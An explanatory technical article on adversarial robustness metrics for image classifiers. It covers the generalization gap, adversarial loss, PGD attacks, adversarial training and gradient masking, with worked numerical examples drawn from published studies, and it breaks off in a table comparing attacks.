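# Generalization gap and adversarial loss as robustness metrics for image classifiers

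## Background: image classifiers under attack

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on labeled images sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters. These networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the parameters can easily make them return the wrong label by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the ability to return the right label despite such alterations. Researchers often describe it with two numbers. The generalization gap under attack is the difference between a network's error on altered training images and its error on altered images it was not trained on. The adversarial loss is the average cross-entropy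 penalty over altered images.

### From pixels to a loss

The usual small test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and so on). Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each picture as 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A picture is therefore a list of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255.

A CIFAR-10 classifier turns those 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class. The scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

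$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The label that the network returns is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label $y$. For a single image, the loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the correct class. Suppose a network with three classes produces logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for ship when shown a picture of a cat. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss is $-\ln 0.665$, or about 0.41. If the picture had shown a ship, the same logits would have given a loss of 2.41.

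The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and it has no upper limit. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.30, on every image. Error is a cruder measure because each image counts as either right or wrong. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on one misclassified image and 0.0001 on another, both add the same amount to the error, but their losses are 0.92 and 9.21.

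Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a large set of labeled images. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, and uses it to adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

The same calculus can be used to change the image instead of the parameters. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) held the parameters fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, keeping every pixel value within its valid range. They found such changes, usually too small to see, for every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of randomly chosen images, AlexNet, an influential early image network,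 labeled every altered image an ostrich.

Whether a change to an image fools a classifier depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size, so general sensitivity to noise does not explain adversarial errors. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Its accuracy was zero on adversarial versions of such digits, which looked almost untouched.

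Any classifier fails if the attacker may repaint the whole picture, so a measurement of robustness needs a limit fixed in advance. Researchers write the limit as a perturbation set, the collection of all changes $\delta$ that the attacker may add to an image $x$:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest amount by which any single value changes. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$, with $\delta$ inside the set, that the classifier gets wrong.

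The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, written this way because most code rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. On the original scale the budget is 8 levels, so an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can change all 3,072 values at once, each up or down. The common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which allows a change of half the full range to one value or about 2.3 levels to every value. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. So neither set of allowed changes contains the other, and a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget.

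Both norms are rough proxies for whether two images look the same to a person. Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) point out in their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that small rotations and shifts of a picture fall outside sets of this kind.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up over many pixels. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$, and lowers every value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, raises the logit by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if $\varepsilon$ is 8 levels out of 255 and the weights average 0.01 in size, the logit rises by 0.96, almost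 the whole distance between "cat" and "dog" in the example above. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them over short distances for the same attack to work.

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies that trick to a real network in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small, undefended network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With ε set to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, the attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

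### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a min-max problem.

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by making an allowed change to an image, given the parameters. Training looks for the parameters that make this loss as small as possible on average. Mądry and colleagues called the inner maximum the "adversarial loss". If it is small enough on an image, no allowed change can make the classifier mislabel that image.

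In practice, the average is taken over the training images. For each batch, the program searches for a damaging perturbation of each image against the current parameters, then updates the parameters as in ordinary training, but on the perturbed images. Because the perturbations depend on the parameters, the program must search for new ones after each update. Danskin's theorem justifies following the gradient at the worst-case perturbation, though its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues still found that the adversarial training loss fell steadily.

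That leaves the inner search. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which replaces the single large step of the fast gradient sign method with several small ones. The name is slightly confusing, since the attacker climbs the loss. One step under an ℓ∞ budget is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big)$$

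where $\alpha$ is the step size. To see what it does, follow one red value of 120 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget; say the value starts at 127, a change of +7.

1. **Gradient.** The attack computes how the loss changes as this value increases. Suppose the derivative is +0.003, so that a brighter red raises the loss slightly.
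2. **Sign.** It keeps only the sign, +1, and throws the size away. The ℓ∞ norm charges nothing extra for moving every value at once, so even a value with a tiny derivative is worth moving.
3. **Step.** It adds 2 levels, which takes the value to 129, a change of +9.
4. **Projection.** A change of +9 breaks the budget, so the attack clips it back to +8, and the value ends the step at 128.

The other 3,071 values go through the same four operations at the same time. The attack then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats the process. Recomputing the gradient improves on a single step because the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss 8 levels away. PGD-10 uses ten such steps.

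Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in this way, with a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of size 2. Its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a similar network with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. All three attacks used the same budget.

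### Training, validation and test images

A network can do well on its training images and badly on others, so researchers divide their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as the step size or when to stop training. They should use the test set only at the end, to estimate performance on new images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early example of adversarial validation. During their adversarial training on MNIST, the error on clean validation images had nearly leveled off while the error on attacked validation images was still changing, so they used the attacked images to decide how long to train.

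Images are divided into training and test sets because a network can overfit, meaning it fits peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how severe overfitting can be. They trained a small version of Inception, a network design from Google, on CIFAR-10, and it classified 100% of the training images and 89% of the test images correctly. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones, so the network could only memorize them. It again reached 100% on the training images but got 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

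Training accuracy alone therefore cannot separate a network that has learned to recognize cats from one that has memorized 50,000 arbitrary labels. In this experiment, the gap between training and test accuracy separates them, at 11 points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones. The gap may be less informative on attacked images. In ordinary training, long runs that drive the training error to zero usually do not harm test performance. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that long runs do harm test performance in adversarial training, an effect it calls robust overfitting.

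### The datasets and the two kinds of network

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images but no validation set, so anyone who wants one must hold back some of the training images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class. The version of ImageNet in common use has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual recognition contest that began in 2010 and used ImageNet's images. The usual ℓ∞ perturbation budget is 8/255 on both CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

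The later comparisons involve two families of network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Residual networks (ResNets) and their wider variants belong to this family. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. Its attention layers let every patch influence every other from the first layer, and it has to learn most spatial relations from data.

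That difference makes vision transformers less accurate when training data are scarce. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularization (techniques that reduce overfitting), were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the ResNets. These results are for clean images and do not establish which family resists attack better.

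### Which of two networks is more robust?

Suppose a team has trained one network of each kind on CIFAR-10 with the same budget and has to decide which is more robust. Bunzel (2026) observes in *VanillaBench* that reports usually give two numbers, clean accuracy and robust accuracy under a standard attack such as AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run together. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey, for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

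Those two figures don't measure how the network did on attacked versions of its training images, or how much probability it gave the correct class when it was wrong. The team could measure the first with the generalization gap under attack and the second with the adversarial test loss. If one network had the smaller gap and the other had the lower loss, the team would have to decide which of these numbers to rely on.

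## How the generalization gap and adversarial loss are defined

People test a classifier to learn how it will do on new images. Statisticians model each pair of an image $x$ and its correct label $y$ as a random draw from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the training set $S$ as a finite sample from the same distribution. An average over $\mathcal{D}$ is a population quantity, and an average over a finite set of images is an empirical one. Robust error and adversarial loss can each be defined either way.

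### Robust error and adversarial loss

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, define the population robust error of a network $f_\theta$ as

$$E_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the label that the network returns, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The maximum is 1 as soon as a single allowed change fools the network. The average is therefore the share of images on which a perfect attacker would succeed.

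The adversarial loss has the same form, with the cross-entropy $L$ in place of the zero-or-one count:

$$\bar{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call this the expected adversarial risk, where "risk" is the statistical term for average loss. Averaging over the images in $S$ instead of $\mathcal{D}$ gives the empirical versions, $E_S$ and $\bar{L}_S$.

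Error is easier to interpret, but it is nearly useless for training. It stays constant until some image flips from right to wrong, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) add in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimizing error is NP-hard in general, even with a budget of zero, so no known efficient method works in every case. Training programs minimize a smooth substitute instead, usually cross-entropy.

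The loss puts an upper bound on the error. If a network misclassifies an image, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The share of errors on any set of attacked images is therefore at most the mean loss divided by $\ln 2$. For example, a mean adversarial loss of 0.1 means the robust error is below 14.5%. A high mean loss does not imply a high error, because a few images with very large losses can produce it.

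Nobody can compute the population values, which would require unlimited images and a perfect attacker, so researchers use the test set in place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a concrete attack such as PGD-10 in place of the maximum. With 10,000 test images and a true robust error of 50%, the measured error has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point. Using a concrete attack biases the error downward, since PGD can miss a change to the image that would have fooled the classifier. Rice and colleagues use "robust error" to mean the error rate under a PGD attack, which makes the choice of attack part of the definition.

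### The gap and the identity behind it

Kim and colleagues define the robust generalization gap as the population robust error minus the robust error on the training set. In practice this means

$$g(\theta) = E_{\text{test}}(\theta) - E_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

Other papers state the gap in terms of accuracy. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, subtract robust test accuracy from robust training accuracy, by default under PGD-10. Accuracy is one minus error, so this is the same number:

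$$(1 - E_{\text{train}}) - (1 - E_{\text{test}}) = E_{\text{test}} - E_{\text{train}}$$

The training and test terms of the gap must be measured with the same attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 4.2 percentage points more accurate against seven PGD steps than against twenty. Attacking its training images with seven steps and its test images with twenty would therefore widen the gap by about that much, without any change in how well the network generalizes.

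Rearranging the definition gives an identity:

$$\text{robust test error} = \text{robust training error} + \text{gap}$$

Robust test error equals robust training error plus the generalization gap. This holds for every network by arithmetic, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. Separating the two terms is useful because they have different causes. Robust training error measures fit, meaning how well training made the network withstand attacks on images it had seen. The gap measures how much of that success fails to carry over to new images. The sum matters to users because all their images are new.

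Researchers usually interpret the gap as memorization, with good reason. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) showed that networks can memorize random labels for attacked images as well as clean ones. Large gaps also occur with correct labels. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Kim and colleagues trained classified 100% of the attacked training images correctly. These networks had gaps of at least 35 percentage points, because none of the networks in the study exceeded 65% accuracy on the attacked test images.

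The gap is only a rough measure of memorization. It varies slightly with the random choice of test images. It also depends on whether training error is measured on the original training images or on altered copies. Many programs train on randomly cropped and flipped copies, which are often harder to classify than the originals. When they are harder, measuring training error on them makes the gap smaller, even though the network is the same.

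Suppose model A has a robust training error of 0% and a gap of 50 points, while model B has a robust training error of 48% and a gap of 2 points. Both misclassify half of the attacked test images, even though B ranks far ahead by gap and A ranks far ahead by training error. The two models need different improvements. A has no training error left to remove, so any progress has to come from reducing the gap. Closing B's gap completely would still leave it wrong on 48% of attacked test images, so B needs a better fit to the training data.

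Real networks show a milder version of this. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same residual network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked each result with twenty PGD steps. Ordinary adversarial training gave a test error of 50.5%, made up of 25.5% training error and a gap of 25.0 points. A variant that generates its training attacks differently gave a test error of 51.6%, made up of 37.0% training error and a gap of 14.6 points. Its gap was about ten points smaller, but it failed on slightly more test images. They also tested an undefended network with 94.85% clean accuracy. The attack fooled it on every test image, and its gap was zero, so the attack must have fooled it on every training image too.

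### A gap in loss is a different quantity

The gap above counts errors, but much of the theoretical literature defines it as a difference between average losses. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) defines the robust generalization gap as $\bar{L}_{\mathcal{D}} - \bar{L}_S$, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) does the same with squared loss instead of cross-entropy. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a difference of losses in their theory and a difference of accuracies in their results.

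Models A and B show how far the two can diverge. Suppose that on attacked images the networks give the correct class these probabilities:

- Model A gives it 0.99 on every training image. On test images it gives 0.9 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong.
- Model B gives it 0.9 when it is right and 0.2 when it is wrong on training images. On test images it gives 0.9 when it is right but only 0.001 when it is wrong.

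| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training error | 0% | 48% |
| Robust test error | 50% | 50% |
| Gap in error | 50 points | 2 points |
| Adversarial training loss | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial test loss | 0.86 | 3.51 |
| Gap in loss | 0.85 | 2.68 |

B has a much smaller gap in error but a much larger gap in loss. The probabilities are invented to make the contrast obvious, but the same mechanism occurs in real networks. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) traced the rise in test loss late in adversarial training mainly to extremely high losses on test images that the network already misclassified. Higher loss on these images widens the gap in loss without changing the gap in error.

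A gap in error cannot exceed 100 percentage points, while a gap in cross-entropy has no upper limit. A standard theorem for bounding the gap assumes a loss with a fixed maximum. Yin and Ruan (2024) acknowledge in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* that they therefore cannot use the theorem to derive an upper bound on the population cross-entropy.

Papers also use the term "generalization error" inconsistently. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) and *S2O* (2026) use it for the difference between population and empirical loss, while *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses "adversarial generalization error" for the population loss itself. Model B's value is estimated at 2.68 under the first definition and 3.51 under the second.

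### Other differences that researchers call a gap

Many papers report clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, lists clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and "their gap" for a fixed set of 9,085 CIFAR-10 test images. The calculation uses no training images, so this gap does not measure overfitting. It equals what Zhang and colleagues (2019) call the boundary error, which is the share of images that a classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. For the Mądry network, the gap was 41.5 percentage points under a 20-step PGD attack.

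A classifier can have a small boundary error and still be inaccurate. The 2019 paper gives an example with points spread evenly along a line, where the correct label switches between positive and negative every ε. The classifier that labels every clean point correctly has a robust error of 100%, because an attacker can push any point into a neighboring interval. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half of them with or without an attack, so the difference between its clean and robust accuracies is zero.

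Rice and colleagues measure how much robust test error rises from its lowest point during training to the end of the run. Their CIFAR-10 network's error rose from 43.2% to 51.4%, a difference of 8.2 points. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the difference was 22.8 points. Because both errors are measured on test data, the difference measures robust overfitting, the damage from training too long. Keeping the network from the point of lowest test error makes this difference zero by definition, but that network may still have a large generalization gap.

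Another kind of gap is the difference in performance between two networks. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) train a robust model on attacked data and a standard model on clean data from the same training set. They subtract the standard model's loss on clean test data from the robust model's and call the result the "cross generalization gap". It measures how much adversarial training worsens performance on clean data, and they proved that more data increases it in some simple models. Yin and Ruan call a very similar difference the "generalization gap", which is easy to misread. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) also compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one, but on attacked data, and calls the difference the "robust error gap".

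The attacks can differ too. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes may later face attackers who can also rotate the image or use a larger budget. Dai and colleagues write $a$ and $b$, in effect, for the changes allowed in training and the changes allowed at test time, and split the total into two parts:

$$\bar{L}^{\,b}_{\mathcal{D}} - \bar{L}^{\,a}_{S} = \underbrace{\big(\bar{L}^{\,b}_{\mathcal{D}} - \bar{L}^{\,a}_{\mathcal{D}}\big)}_{\text{unseen attacks}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar{L}^{\,a}_{\mathcal{D}} - \bar{L}^{\,a}_{S}\big)}_{\text{unseen images}}$$

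The part for unseen images is the gap in loss defined earlier. The part for unseen attacks would remain even with unlimited training data. If the attacker at test time can make only changes that were allowed in training, the part for unseen attacks is zero or negative, so the part for unseen images is an upper limit on the total.

This distinction matters when reading comparisons of architectures. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) train networks against ℓ∞ attacks and test them against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, and they use the resulting worst-case test accuracy as their measure of robust generalization. Because this measure does not subtract test accuracy from training accuracy, a network can score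 well on it even if its accuracy is much higher on training images.

"Unseen" can also refer to classes. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied models that match images to text descriptions and can therefore label classes absent from adversarial training. The loss on attacked images rose for those new classes but stayed stable for the training classes. They track the attacked loss minus the clean loss on test images, a gap that also involves no training images.

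### Other losses that researchers call adversarial

The loss that a training program minimizes is often not the mean cross-entropy on attacked images, which causes some confusion. Luo and colleagues write $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ for the quantity the attacker maximizes and $\mathcal{L}_{AT}$ for the loss the training method minimizes on attacked images. $\mathcal{L}_{AT}$ may be plain cross-entropy or something more elaborate.

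TRADES, the training method from the 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues, is a common elaborate case. It adds a penalty to the clean loss for any change in the network's output under attack:

$$-\ln p_y(x) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much stability under attack counts relative to clean accuracy. Another method, MART, keeps the cross-entropy on attacked images and adds a KL penalty that is heavier where the network gives the correct class a low probability.

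These objectives give different numbers for identical behavior. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on a clean image and 0.5 on the attacked version, the adversarial loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. The TRADES objective is 0.42 with $\lambda = 1$ and 1.38 with $\lambda = 6$. Training curves from two methods therefore cannot show which network has the lower adversarial loss. Comparing them requires computing plain cross-entropy for both networks, under the same attack and on the same images.

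"Adversarial loss" also has an unrelated meaning in work on generative adversarial networks, where one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. In that setting, the loss measures how well the second network does so, and it involves no perturbation budget.

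## How adversarial loss is estimated and where the estimate misleads

Researchers estimate robust error and adversarial loss by running a specific attack, because the exact maximum over all allowed changes is infeasible to compute. *RobustBench*, the paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues behind a public leaderboard of robust networks, states that computing exact robust accuracy under a norm budget is NP-hard even for a single-layer network.

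### Measured loss and error are lower bounds

Suppose an attack finds an altered image within the budget that has a loss of 1.5. The worst allowed image then has a loss of at least 1.5, and possibly much more. The same reasoning applies to every test image, so the measured adversarial loss, averaged over the test set, is a lower bound on the true average. An attack can also miss adversarial examples, so measured robust error is a lower bound and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

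Certification methods, unlike attacks, give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving for some images that no allowed change alters the label. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds off their leaderboard because the bounds are often far below the true value, especially for models trained without certification.

No attack can overstate the true loss, so it is always valid to run several and keep the highest loss found for each image. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele did this for the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with 20 PGD steps from each of ten random starting points.

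The choice of attack can change measured robust accuracy by several percentage points, even on a network with no known peculiarities. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked a CIFAR-100 network with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps per run. Its robust accuracy was 44.06% when the attack maximized cross-entropy and 39.59% when it maximized a loss based on differences between logits. Targeting specific wrong classes one after another lowered it to 38.81%, but took almost six times the computing time of the cross-entropy attack.

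Adding more steps does not reliably bring the estimate closer to the true adversarial loss, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the estimate's accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value reached by an attack that adjusts its step size.

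Each estimate also covers only one budget, and classifiers can rank differently at another. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured the robust error of small CIFAR-10 networks, four of them trained for robustness by different methods. The adversarially trained network had the lowest error of the four (38%) with a budget of 1/255, but the highest (92%) with a budget of 8/255. Between the same two budgets, the error of a network trained with a different robust loss rose only from 43% to 73%.

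### A lower loss can go with a higher error

As explained earlier, robust error is at most the adversarial loss divided by $\ln 2$. Measured losses rarely give a guarantee about robust error, because the bound requires the exact worst-case loss and an attack supplies only a lower bound on that. If PGD finds a mean loss of 0.1, the error ceiling of 14.4% applies only to the images that PGD returned, and a better attack may find images with far higher loss and error.

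The ceiling also reaches 100% at a loss of 0.693, so it doesn't limit the robust error at or above that loss. Real networks usually have higher losses. Stutz and colleagues measured adversarial test losses between 1.02 and 1.98 for eight published CIFAR-10 networks, which puts the ceilings between 147% and 286%. The networks' robust errors under AutoAttack were between 40.8% and 57.6%.

Above 0.693, then, loss and error can move independently. Take two invented networks, C and D, and suppose that the attack on them is perfect:

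| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images classified correctly | 50% | 60% |
| Correct-class probability when right | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Correct-class probability when wrong | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Loss from the images it gets right | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Loss from the images it gets wrong | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.95 | 1.26 |

Model C has the lower loss, yet it misclassifies 50% of the attacked images and D only 40%. About 95% of D's loss comes from the images it gets wrong, where it is confident in the wrong label. C has low confidence on every image, which raises its loss a little on the images it gets right and lowers it a lot on the others. D is the better choice for someone who will act on the returned label. The loss would be more relevant to someone who uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which images to pass to a person.

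The eight published networks contain a similar pair. One by Pang and colleagues had the highest adversarial loss, 1.98, and a robust error of 45.8%. One by Wong and colleagues had a lower loss, 1.37, but the highest robust error, 57.6%. The Pang network's loss was already 1.84 on clean images, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 0.16 for the correct class, barely above the 0.10 that an even spread over ten classes would give. It still classified about 85% of clean images correctly, because each of the other classes usually had a lower probability.

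### Changing the loss without changing any label

Multiplying all the logits of a network by the same positive number leaves their order alone, so every image keeps its label. The probabilities change, and the loss changes with them. The logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for ship from the background section show how much:

| Logits multiplied by | Loss if the picture shows a cat | Loss if it shows a ship |
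|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 20.00 |

Scaling up a network's logits lowers the loss on images it classifies correctly and sharply raises the loss on images it gets wrong. Researchers usually describe the scale by a temperature, the number they divide the logits by before applying softmax, so a temperature below one makes a network more confident.

As the logits shrink toward zero, the probabilities even out and the loss on every image approaches $\ln 10$, or 2.30, for ten classes. A ten-class network with an adversarial loss well above 2.30 can therefore always lower it by shrinking its logits, without classifying any more images correctly. For example, the baseline network that Stutz and colleagues trained adversarially to the end of a long run had an adversarial loss of 3.91. Across all their networks, they found that reducing the loss had little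 effect on robust error when the loss was above about 2.3, but lowered robust error when the loss was below that.

Robust networks also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Croce and colleagues searched for the temperature that best aligned each network's confidence with its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. For most networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, this temperature was below one, meaning the networks were underconfident. Before temperature scaling, confidence and accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average and by 70 points for one network, compared with 4 points for an undefended network. This mismatch therefore partly determines how networks rank by raw adversarial loss.

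Label smoothing has a similar effect through training. Instead of asking for a probability of one for the correct class, it asks for $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K$, and for $\alpha/K$ for each of the other classes, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ sets the amount of smoothing. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) write the smoothed loss in terms of the margins $M_i$, the amounts by which the correct logit exceeds each of the others:

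$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i \ne y} M_i + \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

The second term is ordinary cross-entropy, which always falls as the margins grow. The first term penalizes large margins, so the total loss is smallest at a finite margin. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.9$, the minimum occurs when the correct class has a probability of 0.19 and each of the others has 0.09, a margin of only 0.75. Fu and colleagues observed logits from about −0.08 to 0.7 at this setting, compared with −5 to 15 without smoothing.

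When Stutz and colleagues added label smoothing to adversarial training, the adversarial test loss fell by almost half, from 3.91 to 2.12, but robust error under AutoAttack fell only from 62.8% to 61.2%, a difference of 16 images out of 1,000. Giving a fraction of the training images random labels, which produces the same target probabilities on average, reduced the error much more, to 55.0% at the best setting. So softer targets do not always have such a small effect on error.

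### When a gradient-based attack fails

So far the scale of the logits has changed only how a given set of attacked images is scored. It can also stop the attack from finding them. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct label, $p_y$ is nearly one and every other $p_i$ is nearly zero, so every term in the gradient is nearly zero. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would not matter by itself. But once the correct logit leads the others by roughly 100, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the remaining probabilities to exactly zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so the attack leaves the pixels unchanged.

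Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes no predicted label, made PGD far more effective. A cross-entropy attack on the original logits reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so they had evidently not relied on a cross-entropy attack on unscaled logits.

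This is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks on a model fail even though adversarial examples exist. Very large logits are one of several causes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists defenses that break the gradient with non-differentiable steps, make the gradient random, or repeat a computation so many times that the gradient explodes or vanishes. Masking was once the norm in published work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of the nine defenses it examined from one leading conference relied on it.

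Label smoothing produced a particularly clear overestimate. Fu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images only, with $\alpha = 0.9$, so it had never seen an attacked image. They compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same architecture:

| Attack, budget 8/255 | Label smoothing only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD-10 | 64.01% | 52.32% |
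| PGD-20 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD with 20 diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

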